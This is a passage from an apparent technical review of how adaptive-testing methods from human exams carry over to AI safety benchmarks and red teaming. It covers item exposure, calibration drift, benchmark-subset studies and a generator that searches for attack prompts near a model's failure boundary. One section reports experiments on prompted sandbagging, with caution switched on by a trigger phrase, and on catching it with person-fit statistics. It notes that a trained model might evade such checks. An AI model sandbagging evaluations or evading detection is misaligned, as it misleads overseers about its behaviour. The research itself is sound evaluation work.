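Suppose the program would select an item for 80% of test-takers and the limit is 25%. The developers set the first factor on the right to 0.31. Each time the program selects the item, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.31 or less, the test-taker gets the item. Otherwise the program sets the item aside for the rest of that test and tries the next best one. Blocking one item makes the program select others more often, so developers have to find the right values by simulating the exam repeatedly, and again if the item bank or the test-taker population changes.

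This lottery limits an item's exposure only across all test-takers combined, so it would not have stopped Kelly's hard item from reaching nearly every able candidate. Later versions set a separate limit at each ability level. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) describes a comparison of five methods in which one with separate limits controlled exposure best but lost some precision, particularly for test-takers of very high or very low ability.

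Chang and Ying's *a-stratified multistage computerized adaptive testing* (1999) divides the item bank into layers by discrimination. The test starts with the least discriminating layer and moves up, and within each layer the program picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate. The idea is to save the most discriminating items for later, because they are wasted while the estimate may still be far from the examinee's true ability.

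Hard items are often also the most discriminating, which leaves the lower layers short of hard items. The remedy is to sort the bank by difficulty first, cut it into small blocks, and send one item from each block to each layer. Barrada, Mazuela and Olea tested this in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, with 30-item tests, banks of 250 items and 5,000 simulated test-takers per bank. When difficulty and discrimination correlated at 0.5, blocking made item use about 74% less uneven and slightly reduced the typical error in ability estimates, from 0.302 to 0.291.

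Unlike Barrada and colleagues, Chang and Ying compared stratified selection with ordinary selection by maximum information, and Georgiadou and colleagues report that stratifying made the test somewhat less efficient. Gu, Ling and Qu (2019), in *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, link this loss to using too few highly discriminating items late in the test, and describe a version that takes more items from the more discriminating layers.

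Van der Linden and Veldkamp's method holds its lottery before the test starts. The program first decides at random which of the overused items this test-taker may receive. Then, before each question, it does the following:

1. It assembles a complete "shadow test" that contains every question already asked, leaves out the ineligible items, satisfies all the rules about content, and gives the most information at the current ability estimate.
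2. It asks the most informative question in the shadow test that the test-taker has not yet seen.
3. It returns the other unused questions to the bank, updates the ability estimate and starts again.

After each test-taker, the program also updates each item's chance of being eligible. As long as it can always assemble a valid test, the rule is:

new chance = old chance × (exposure limit / exposure rate so far), up to a maximum of 1

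If an item was open to everyone and reached 70% of them, its chance of being open would be cut to 0.25/0.70, or 0.36. Developers don't need to run simulations beforehand, and they can remove a leaked item without recalculating everything else.

In the Law School Admission Test simulation, this method enforced a 25% exposure limit on a 50-item test that also had to satisfy 433 content rules. Across 10,000 simulated test-takers, no item exceeded the limit by more than one percentage point, and the bias and squared error of the ability estimates were practically the same as with no limit. Van der Linden and Veldkamp explain that the lottery blocked only about 17 units per test-taker, a small addition to the existing content rules. The bank was also 15 times as long as the test, so it had good substitutes for blocked items. With a smaller bank, the same limit might have made the ability estimates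 less accurate.

The studies that Georgiadou and colleagues review differ on which method is best. One found that stratifying reduced precision only slightly and that the Sympson-Hetter lottery reduced it more. Another found that stratifying performed poorly on every measure and that choosing at random among the six most informative items worked best. Both used items with several score levels instead of pass or fail, and their different item banks and scoring models probably explain much of the disagreement.

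These exposure-control methods mainly replace an overused item near the test-taker's ability level with a less-used one of similar difficulty, so each person's test still doesn't cover the whole range of difficulty. *Influence of Item Pool Characteristics on Repeated Measures for Student Growth* (2014) points out that such methods guarantee an upper limit on an item's use but no lower limit.

### When an item's difficulty changes

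*Calibration drift* is a change over time in an item's true difficulty or discrimination while its recorded values stay the same. *The study of the effect of item parameter drift on ability estimation* (Sahin Kursad, Cokluk Bokeoglu and Cikrikci, 2022) lists causes including leaks, overuse, changes in what schools teach, and historical and cultural change. Adding a topic to the curriculum makes questions about it easier for everyone, whereas a leak makes a question easier only for the people who saw it.

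That difference has a large effect on scores. The table below assumes a long adaptive test in which every item has a = 1 and a recorded difficulty equal to the test-taker's estimated ability. In the middle column, some items have become one unit easier than recorded. In the last column, the test-taker has memorised the same share of items and always gets them right.

| Share of items affected | Rise in estimated ability if those items are one unit easier | Rise in estimated ability if the test-taker has memorised them |
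|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | no limit |

The last row follows from how an adaptive test settles on an estimate, which is at the difficulty where the test-taker gets half the items right. Someone who has memorised half the items in the pool never falls below that rate, so the program keeps raising the difficulty until it runs out of harder items. If Kaplan's figure of 70% to 80% was roughly right, a student who had memorised its list could have reached the top of the scale.

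Simulations of ordinary drift show small effects. Sahin Kursad and colleagues made 5%, 10% or 20% of items easier by 0.5, 0.75 or 1 unit, in banks of 200 to 1,000 items, with 1,000 or 5,000 test-takers and three rounds of testing. They ran 288 conditions, including those without drift, 100 times each. Bias grew with the amount of drift, and the share of affected items mattered most, explaining 58% to 88% of the variation in bias. But the totals in their analysis imply that bias had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.05 units, while their tests could stop with a standard error just under 0.40.

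When items become easier, test-takers should look more able than they are, but in this study they looked less able. Sahin Kursad and colleagues suggest that this may be because drift went in only one direction or because some people answered suitable items incorrectly, but neither explains the reversal. The reversal would make sense if the simulation had lowered the recorded difficulties and left the true ones unchanged. In that case, the size of the effect would still be a fair guide. It is close to the roughly 0.06 expected from the middle column's logic for the same mix of conditions.

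Sahin Kursad and colleagues cite nine earlier studies and class six of them as also finding that drift had a small and insignificant effect on ability estimates. One of the six, by Deng and Melican, followed a real college placement test over four time points. Very few items had drifted, and none had done so because of frequent use.

Many of these studies assume that an item drifts for everyone. Han and Guo (2011), in *Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change*, object that a leak reaches only some test-takers, so they simulated drift for that group alone. It had a very limited short-term effect on the recorded item values. This is more reassuring about the item bank than about individual scores. When few people have seen a leaked item, its overall pass rate hardly changes, so routine recalibration may miss the leak while those few people gain as much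 as the last column of the table suggests. In another simulation, described by Sahin Kursad and colleagues, Aksu Dünya exposed only a subgroup to the drifted items. Average ability estimates changed less than the accuracy of pass/fail decisions.

### Choosing items because of their errors

An item's discrimination is estimated from a limited sample of test-takers, so some recorded values are too high and others too low. A program that selects items for high discrimination will pick too many of the overestimated ones. Statisticians call this *capitalisation on chance*. *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, by van der Linden and Glas, treats it as a general problem of choosing the best subset from noisy measurements.

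Suppose all 200 items in a bank have a true discrimination of 1, and each discrimination is estimated with a standard error of 0.2. The 20 highest estimates will average about 1.35. A test made of those 20 items would report a standard error for the test-taker's ability that is about a quarter smaller than the real one. If the test ends when the reported error is small enough, it will end too early.

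Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, ran simulations based on a real English grammar test, with banks of 197 and 788 items, tests of 20 to 40 items, and calibration samples of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 people. In adaptive tests, estimated precision exceeded actual precision by up to 40% across broad ranges of ability. This error was worst with small calibration samples and with banks that were large compared to the test. It was far worse in adaptive tests than in tests made of randomly chosen items.

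Building a large bank, as advised, makes it easier to limit exposure, but it also gives the program more overestimated items to choose from. Olea and colleagues also summarise an earlier simulation by van der Linden and Glas, in which the items calibrated on the smallest samples, especially those of only 250 people, came up most often. The Sympson-Hetter lottery solved only part of the problem.

One solution is to calibrate the bank twice on separate samples, using one set of values to choose items and the other to score them. An item that seemed highly discriminating by chance in the first sample will usually seem ordinary in the second. Another solution is to ignore discrimination and pick the item whose difficulty is closest to the ability estimate. Olea and colleagues describe a comparison by Willse in which this method gave nearly unbiased reports of precision, although other studies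 show that it makes the ability estimates less accurate.

This problem may also affect safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated their items on at most 192 models, fewer than the 250 people in van der Linden and Glas's smallest samples.

### Thin banks and unbalanced content

Item banks tend to have many items for average test-takers and few for very strong or very weak ones. In a bank of 500 items whose difficulties follow a standard normal distribution, about 191 items lie within half a unit of the average and only about 11 lie within half a unit of 2.5. A 30-item test for someone with an ability of 2.5 has to use nearly all of those 11 and fill the rest with items that are too easy. In one study reviewed by Georgiadou and colleagues, three methods of exposure control gave similar reliability and error overall, but none performed adequately for test-takers at the extremes.

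Stocking analysed five working item banks to see how large a bank needs to be. She concluded that a bank equivalent to six to eight paper tests could support an adaptive test half as long as one paper test. The LSAT simulation shows how much the required size also depends on what the test has to cover.

Selecting items purely for information can also distort the content of a test. If geometry questions are harder than arithmetic questions, strong students will get mostly geometry and weak students mostly arithmetic, and their scores will no longer measure the same thing. *Content balancing* prevents this by setting quotas. The 433 rules in the LSAT simulation covered subject matter, question type, gender and minority orientation, the position of the correct answer and the number of words. One version of stratification also balances content, by dividing the bank by subject before sorting it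 by difficulty and discrimination.

### What carries over to red teaming

Some of these problems largely disappear when the test-taker is a language model. A generator can write new items where the bank is thin, so a tester doesn't have to make do with 11 hard ones. A tester can also give the same item to the same model version thousands of times in separate conversations. The model retains no memory of earlier attempts, so heavy use during testing doesn't make the item easier. If a fixed version's pass rate on an item changes by more than chance allows, the tester knows to look for a change in the judge or the test setup.

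Exposure becomes a problem again once test items enter a model's training data, either by accident or because developers deliberately train on successful attacks. A model trained on a fifth of the items may then pass those without being much safer on others, like the candidate who memorised a fifth of the exam. New items help only if they differ in substance, because a model trained to resist an attack may also resist a reworded version of it. Attackers trained against a fixed target tend to repeat one tactic, so exposure limits for red teaming would need to apply to tactics as well as individual prompts.

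Capitalisation on chance carries over too, but it is easier to fix. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 prompts that each break the target 30% of the time, and a tester tries each one five times. Two or three will probably succeed on all five tries and look completely reliable. Rerunning those prompts and counting only the new responses corrects the mistake, for the same reason that a second calibration sample does. Difficulty is harder to check this way, because a new item has no recorded difficulty until several models have responded to it, and a scale calibrated on older models can drift.

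Content balancing matters at least as much in red teaming as in exams. Without quotas, a generator can use its whole budget on the kinds of failure that are easiest to place near the frontier. But quotas, like the subscores in Weiss's psychiatric example, work only for categories someone has thought to list.

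## Statistical studies of adaptive selection on existing safety benchmarks

Two research groups tried adaptive testing on real safety benchmarks in 2026, and both found that a small fraction of the items can reproduce most of a benchmark's results. Spagliardi and colleagues used six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. Their data also give a first indication of whether the problems known from test theory and human exams occur in language models.

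### What the eight benchmarks measure

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each benchmark, which gave every model eight abilities. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to look for a smaller set of traits that could explain the correlations between those abilities. One trait explains 47% of the variance, two explain 69% and three explain 77%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which contain harmful requests, sit at one end of refusal strictness. OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful, sits at the other, so models that do well on HarmBench tend to do badly on it. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer make up truthfulness, although Do-Not-Answer, like HarmBench, consists of harmful requests.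 AdvBench and Health-ORSC make up contextual harm. They are also the only two benchmarks whose judges search the response for set strings, so this trait may partly reflect the scoring method. Some statistical criteria favour two traits over three, and the researchers treat only "at least two" as firmly established.

Short tests have trouble reproducing an average of benchmarks whose scores move in opposite directions. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard without adjustment, 25 adaptively chosen items recovered the models' ranking with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging raised the correlation to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, the same reversal raised the correlation for 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any item-selection method achieved over random selection.

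### How few items are enough

Spagliardi and colleagues repeatedly set aside ten models, calibrated the items on the rest, and gave the ten a short test. They calculated the rank correlation between the short-test results and the full-benchmark scores. The table shows this correlation at the test length where adaptive selection first reached 0.90 or, for SafetyBench, at the length where they stopped testing.

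| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed set | Fixed set from four difficulty bands | Random (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
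| WMDP (Bio) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The savings range from 80% on SimpleSafety to 99.9% on AIR-Bench, but on HarmBench a random sample did as well as adaptive selection. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection never reached 0.90, though a random sample of about 556 items did. This may be because only 19 models were left to calibrate its 11,435 items, although adaptive selection worked on WMDP (Bio) with equally few models. SafetyBench also covers seven categories of safety, which a single scale may describe poorly.

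Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly measured the error in predicting a model's full-benchmark score. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive items gave an error 18% to 34% lower than ten random ones. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 items, and by 50 items random sampling matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer on the average of all eight, where random sampling needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

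Spagliardi and colleagues explain that the lead disappears because AIR-Bench has only a few highly discriminating items, and an adaptive program uses them up quickly. A larger random sample includes many of the same items by chance, and it matches the adaptive program at about 50 items.

Random sampling also does well outside safety. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared selection methods on 70 text, multimodal and agent benchmarks. With 10% of the items from the text benchmarks, random samples missed the full score by 3.17 percentage points on average, compared with 3.26 for a method based on item response theory. But random sampling occasionally produces a large error, when the sample happens to be easier or harder than the whole benchmark. Models tend to fail the same items, so such a sample shifts all their scores in the same direction, and testing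 more models doesn't average out the error. Ling and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing many random samples and keeping the one on which a few trial models score closest to their average on a larger pool.

### Spreading items across four difficulty bands

One of Spagliardi and colleagues' methods comes close to testing whether a tester should spread items across the whole range of difficulty. They build their ordinary fixed set one item at a time, adding whichever item most reduces the total standard error of the calibration models' ability estimates. In the modified version, they divide the benchmark into four equal bands by difficulty and take the best remaining item from each band in turn, so a quarter of the test comes from the easiest quarter of the benchmark.

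At the lengths in the table, the four-band version did better than the ordinary fixed set on three benchmarks, worse on two and the same on HarmBench. Its largest loss was on SimpleSafety (0.84 against 0.90) and its largest gain on SafetyBench (0.91 against 0.82). At a second set of lengths that Spagliardi and colleagues report, from 9 to 260 items, the four-band version was 0.01 lower than the fixed set on five benchmarks and 0.16 higher on SafetyBench (0.84 against 0.68).

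Covering the whole range of difficulty therefore made the results only very slightly worse at many test lengths, even by a measure that gives no credit for finding failures on easy items. But each model answered each chosen item only once, so the easy quarter of the test could reveal only fairly common failures.

### What a short test is built to reproduce

Both studies judge a short test by how well it reproduces the full benchmark's scores or rankings. Neither counts the failures, or the kinds of failure, that each selection method found. Suppose a model fails four of HarmBench's 400 items. A random 17-item test has an 84% chance of missing all four, yet it could correctly place the model among the safest. An adaptive test would probably find more failures, because it would give such a strong model the hardest items. It would still miss unexpected failures on easy items.

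Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make the related point that reproducing a benchmark with fewer items doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. It also doesn't show that the same items will stay informative for future models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives reason to doubt that they will. It compares 11 ways of predicting a full score from a subset on 19 benchmarks. All of them did markedly worse on the models developers most need to test, those stronger than the models used for calibration.

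Even when the overall rank correlation is high, a small set of items can misrank similar models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) compared pairs of models on tests of knowledge and reasoning. When two models differed by two percentage points on the full MMLU-Pro benchmark, no selection method could rank them correctly from ten items more than 65% of the time. Comparing similar models often took about 250 items, and with that many, random sampling was competitive. Safety scores often cluster near the top, as on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, so choosing between two leading models may take many more items than the reported reductions in benchmark size suggest.

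### Discrimination estimates that shrink on a second sample

Discrimination is hard to estimate from fewer than 200 models. If every calibration model above some ability happens to pass an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the discrimination estimate grows without limit.

To see how serious this was, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted the curves to each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured their discrimination in the second. On average over ten splits, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, an extreme form of the capitalisation on chance known from human exams. With a statistical prior that pulls extreme values towards ordinary ones, the items kept 68% and 76%. The researchers used that prior in their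 main results.

Items that keep 68% of their discrimination provide 0.68², or about 46%, of the expected information, so the true standard error is nearly 1.5 times the reported one. At 28%, it would be about 3.6 times the reported one. Calibrating on all the models instead of half should reduce the problem somewhat.

Results on capability benchmarks are more encouraging. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that item values for MGSM and MMLU agree strongly when fitted separately to two halves of a model pool, also with priors. The results are compatible, because values can agree well across a whole benchmark while the 25 highest still shrink. However, an adaptive program relies mostly on the highest values.

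### Whether the data rule out lapses

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also checked whether the curve needs a floor for lucky passes or a ceiling for lapses. They compared the versions by AIC and BIC, two standard measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. Adding a floor improved AIC only on HarmBench, perhaps because the judge is lenient on some items. The four-parameter model, which also adds a ceiling, did not improve either score on any benchmark. This is evidence against large lapses, because a ceiling should noticeably improve the fit if many models failed a tenth of even the easiest items.

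However, this is only moderate evidence because the four-parameter fits did not work properly. Each item had its own floor and ceiling, so the program had to estimate up to about 5,000 parameters from about 170 models. On several benchmarks, adding the ceiling made the fit worse, which is impossible if the program has found the best fit. A lapse rate for each model would have added no more than 192 parameters, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not try it.

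Rare lapses were unlikely to show up in data with one response per item. At temperature zero, a model takes the most probable next word at every step, so failures that start with an unlikely word rarely occur. Repeated runs also disagreed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items, depending partly on the judge. That much disagreement would hide a lapse rate of one in a thousand.

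Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed 188 of the original 5,255 items because they had no valid responses or every model got the same result. This removes the easiest items, where lapses should be most visible, but also some evidence against lapses, because if 192 models each pass an item once, their average failure rate on it is probably below 1.6%.

A single response to a request can miss variation in a model's behavior. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four small open models, 20 times each at a range of temperatures. A judge classed every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one verdict in five runs, though some of the differences came from the judge. At temperature 1, the range was 13% to 24%.

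Most of this instability seems to lie near the frontier. Larsen found that 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Requests containing obviously harmful words also got steadier responses. These results show that sampling a single response misses a lot of variation, but they don't show that models lapse on easy items.

### Using odd response patterns to catch sandbagging

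One of the most widely used person-fit statistics, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the responses, subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation. In the two-parameter model, each response adds the following amount before the division:

(x − P) × a(θ − b)

As before, x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Strongly negative totals indicate an improbable pattern.

| Pass probability P | Amount added by a pass | Amount added by a failure |
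|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +0.05 | −4.55 |
| 0.9 | +0.22 | −1.98 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.98 | +0.22 |
| 0.01 | −4.55 | +0.05 |

Failing an easy item or passing a hard one lowers the total sharply, while a response at the frontier adds nothing either way.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to look for *sandbagging*. Sandbagging usually means deliberately doing badly on a capability test, but here the models acted more cautiously than usual and so appeared safer. A system prompt told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to all 196 HarmBench items in the test in some runs, only to the model's weakest category of harm in others, and only when a trigger phrase appeared in others.

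The threshold for the l_z statistic was set to flag 10% of 171 models running normally. Taking the threshold from real models avoids relying on the standard normal distribution, which l_z doesn't follow when the tester has to estimate ability, as *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains. The statistic flagged 28 of 31 runs with caution in the weakest category (90%) and 29 of 30 with a trigger phrase (97%). It flagged only 11 of 31 runs (35%) in which the model was cautious throughout, because those models looked much like ones that are always strict.

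Comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate works better for detecting uniform caution. The prompts for uniform caution raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, and a 40-item check flagged 84% of those runs. Together, the two methods caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind.

At these rates, if five models in a hundred were sandbagging selectively, person-fit would flag four or five of them along with nine or ten honest ones, so a flag justifies investigation but doesn't prove sandbagging. The experiment used prompted models, and a model trained to evade detection could be harder to catch. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) likewise warns that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate normal response patterns.

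Person-fit also conflicts with frontier targeting because it needs items with nearly certain outcomes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got similar detection rates from 100 randomly chosen HarmBench items, but those items still covered a range of difficulty. If every item had a pass probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the most surprising response possible would lower the total by only 0.24, whereas failing an item with a pass probability of 0.99 would lower it by 4.55.

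Easy items alone are not enough either. In *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007) simulated a 121-item test in which weak test-takers (θ = −1) got 18 randomly chosen items right regardless of ability. When item difficulties ranged from −2.7 to 2.7, the statistic flagged 52% of these test-takers. When difficulties ranged only from −2.7 to −1, it flagged 1%, less than its 5% false-alarm rate, because extra correct answers on easy items make a response pattern look more normal.

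Partly for this reason, adaptive exams need different checks. van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2001), in *CUSUM-Based Person-Fit Statistics for Adaptive Testing*, point out that the usual distributions of person-fit statistics don't hold in adaptive tests, and propose running totals instead. As van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2000) explain in *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items*, the program adds the difference between the actual and expected score to two totals after each item. One total can't fall below zero and the other can't rise above it, and the program flags the test-taker if either passes a set limit. This can reveal a run of unexpected passes even near the frontier, for example if a model becomes cautious partway through a test. It is less suited to catching a model that is cautious from the first item, because the ability estimate rises to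 match.

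## Generating tests at the 50% boundary: Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

The adaptive tests in the last section could only choose from existing items. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, also generates new items, using a search that is rewarded for finding ones the target passes half the time. It is the clearest case of frontier targeting in safety testing, and its appendices are detailed enough to show which items it discards.

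### Building the scale

The method has a separate scale for each of four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful (avoiding over-refusal), following precise instructions, and sticking to a correct fact when the user insists on a false claim (resisting sycophancy). Each item combines a plain request with up to three modifications that tend to make it harder to handle correctly, such as a role-play setting or a persuasive argument. For harmful requests, there are 875 requests and 397 modifications, so each request can be combined with about ten million different sets of three modifications.

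In three categories, one language model combines the request and modifications into a natural message, and another judges the response. The instruction-following category instead uses fixed templates and Python checks.

Wang and colleagues generated 500 random items per category and gave them to a reference panel of nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The protocol allows 40 responses per model and item. They then fitted the one-parameter (Rasch) model, which is the curve from earlier sections with every item's discrimination set to 1. If this model is correct, any suitable panel will give the items the same difficulties, apart from a shift of the whole scale. Letting discrimination vary would weaken that property, and nine models are too few to estimate discrimination well. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* found that difficulty was the most stable item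 value across translations of a benchmark and discrimination the least, which gives some independent support for relying on difficulty.

A new model first takes a short adaptive test. It answers five items spread across the scale, then whichever items have the most Fisher information, 40 times each, until its estimated ability stabilizes. If the estimate stays more than half a unit outside the panel's range, the program searches for about 50 new items near the model's boundary. The panel answers these too, which takes about 18,000 responses and places the items on the existing scale. The program then re-estimates the new model's ability.

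### Searching for items the target passes half the time

The search scores each candidate item by the target's measured pass rate, p:

reward = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

The reward is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.2 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 at p = 0 or 1, so it peaks in the same place as learnability. In practice, the target first responds to each candidate 14 times, and a candidate whose pass rate falls outside a band, normally 30% to 70%, gets no reward, even where the formula would give it some. The target responds 26 more times to each of the others, and the search normally saves only those that end up between 40% and 60%.

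The search tends to reuse requests and modifications that have earned high rewards. It also tends to apply more modifications after a candidate that is too easy and fewer after one that is too hard.

Suppose the search tries a combination of request and modifications that draws an unsafe response 14 times out of 14. Although this attack is reliable, the search gives it no reward, lowers the ratings of the request and modifications involved, and leans towards fewer modifications, so it becomes less likely to try similar attacks.

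### What the 20% to 80% filter removes

An item stays in the item bank only if at least one of the nine panel models passes it between 20% and 80% of the time.

| Pass rates across the panel | Outcome |
|---|---|
| All nine models pass 97% of the time | Dropped |
| All nine models always fail | Dropped |
| Eight models always pass, one always fails | Dropped |
| Eight models always pass, one passes half the time | Kept |

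The item in the first row would produce about 11 failures in the panel's 360 responses, so the raw data would contain clear evidence of a problem that the finished bank omits. At a 3% failure rate, a million such requests in deployment would produce 30,000 failures.

A model that fails an item 1% of the time has a 67% chance (0.99^40) of passing all 40 times. The program also stops testing an item if, after 14 responses each, every panel model has either passed every time or failed every time. If all nine models fail 1% of the time, testing has a 28% chance of stopping there.

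The second row shows the clearest case of the hard-side blind spot, a prompt on which every model in the panel fails every time. The third row is Wang and colleagues' own example. They drop such items because the responses can't be used to place them on the difficulty scale. But an item that reliably makes one model fail and none of the others is very useful to that model's developer.

The filter works well for measuring ability. It keeps 1,191 of the 2,000 items across the four categories and retains 92% to 96% of the information in each. Wang and colleagues compared 15 filtering options and chose this one partly because it avoids items with undefined difficulties.

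They also looked for response patterns that the one-parameter curve could not explain, to check whether the discarded items might reflect a second ability. Preliminary checks in two categories found no strong second pattern. However, they ran these checks on the items they had kept, so the results provide little evidence about the discarded ones.

The filter also limits what the bank can reveal about lapses. On the harmful-request scale, the weakest panel model has an ability of −0.76 and the strongest 1.05. According to the curve, if the weakest model passes an item 80% of the time, the strongest passes it 96% of the time. The strongest model should therefore fail even the easiest items in the bank about 4% of the time, which would hide a lapse rate of one in a thousand.

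### How well the items match their targets

Wang and colleagues tested the search by running it on each panel model and having the whole panel answer the items it found. They then checked whether stronger models had received harder items and how closely the curve predicted each model's pass rate on the items found for it.

| | Harmful requests | Over-refusal | Instruction following | Sycophancy |
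|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items kept in the bank, of 500 | 293 | 299 | 183 | 416 |
| Rank correlation between model ability and difficulty of items found | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Same, leaving out each model's responses to its own items | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Error in predicted pass rates, lowest to highest model | 0.16–0.34 | 0.14–0.26 | 0.16–0.29 | 0.20–0.25 |

The second row of correlations is the fairer test because it excludes the target's own responses, which otherwise help set the difficulty of the items chosen for it. The correlations remain high, though each is based on only nine models. Without the strongest and weakest models, they range from 0.68 to 0.96.

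The scale orders the models well, but its predictions of how often a given model will pass a given item can be far off. With 40 responses at a pass rate of one half, chance alone produces an error of about 0.08. Removing that share leaves errors of roughly 0.12 to 0.33, which come mostly from the curve and its estimated values.

The largest error was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on harmful requests. The search had selected items that this model passed about half the time, but the curve predicted an average pass rate of 83%, so the model failed about three times as often as its position on the scale implied. An adaptive test choosing from a bank would have rated these items as fairly easy for the model and probably skipped them. The search found them because it measures the target's pass rate directly, without using the scale. Generating items at the boundary can therefore expose weaknesses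 that the scale doesn't predict, as long as those weaknesses make the model fail about half the time.

### How much the scale depends on its panel

When a difficulty scale is calibrated on language models, an item's recorded difficulty can change with the choice of panel, even though the item stays the same. This is the reverse of the calibration drift seen in human exams.

Wang and colleagues measured this by removing one panel model at a time and refitting the curve. The median change in difficulty was 0.08 to 0.12 units, depending on the category. They repeated this on simulated responses for which the one-parameter curve was exactly right. The real changes were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as the simulated ones, so sampling noise alone cannot explain them. They mention a second ability as a possible cause but do not claim to have shown it.

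A few items moved much further, with the largest shift in each category between 10.4 and 13.9 units. The filter may be partly responsible, because it requires only one model in the 20% to 80% band. Without that model, the other eight may all pass or all fail every time, and their results then can't determine the item's difficulty.

The models' ability estimates were much more stable. When a removed model was placed back on the scale set by the other eight, its estimate changed by at most 0.08 units, because errors on individual items largely cancel out over a few hundred items.

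Work with larger panels also finds stable rankings. In *RIDE* (2025), a study of rewritten mathematics problems, adding two weaker models to a panel of 35 left the order of difficulty almost unchanged. That is a gentler test than removing one model from nine, and it compares only ranks, which can stay stable while the underlying estimates change. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) fitted a safety scale to 61 model configurations and then to only the 16 base models. No model moved more than one place, but the estimated abilities changed by 0.58 units on average. The two sets of abilities were almost perfectly correlated, so most of this change was probably a shift or stretch of the whole scale. That would not affect a ranking, but it would affect comparisons of scores from separate calibrations.

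A different curve might reduce the errors. Wang and colleagues hid a tenth of the model-item results and tested how well five versions of the curve predicted them. The one-parameter version did best in three categories. On harmful requests, the best version let discrimination vary and added a floor, so that models sometimes pass even the hardest items. Versions with two or three abilities fitted the visible data well but predicted the hidden results much worse, as expected with only nine models.

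None of the five versions had a ceiling, so the comparison provides no evidence about lapses. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) used a neural network to fit a curve with both a floor and a ceiling to general language-model benchmarks. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of a neural one-parameter model (80.0% against 79.7% correct). As with the ceiling in educational tests, a small difference in overall accuracy is weak evidence about rare failures.

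### Models outside the panel's range

Wang and colleagues also tested five models from families the panel didn't include. Of the 20 combinations of model and category, seven fell outside the panel's range. For models inside the range, the short adaptive test differed from the full bank by 0.13 to 0.24 units on average. Outside it, the average gap was 0.74 on harmful requests, 0.38 on over-refusal and 0.71 on sycophancy. It was 0.09 on instruction following, where the one model outside the range was close to the edge.

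They completed the step that adds new items for six of the seven cases:

| Model and category | Panel's range | Short test | Full bank | Short test plus new items | Full bank plus new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| phi-4, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.01 | 1.79 |
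| Falcon-H1R-7B, over-refusal | −1.27 to 0.81 | −1.81 | −2.20 | −2.34 | −2.22 |
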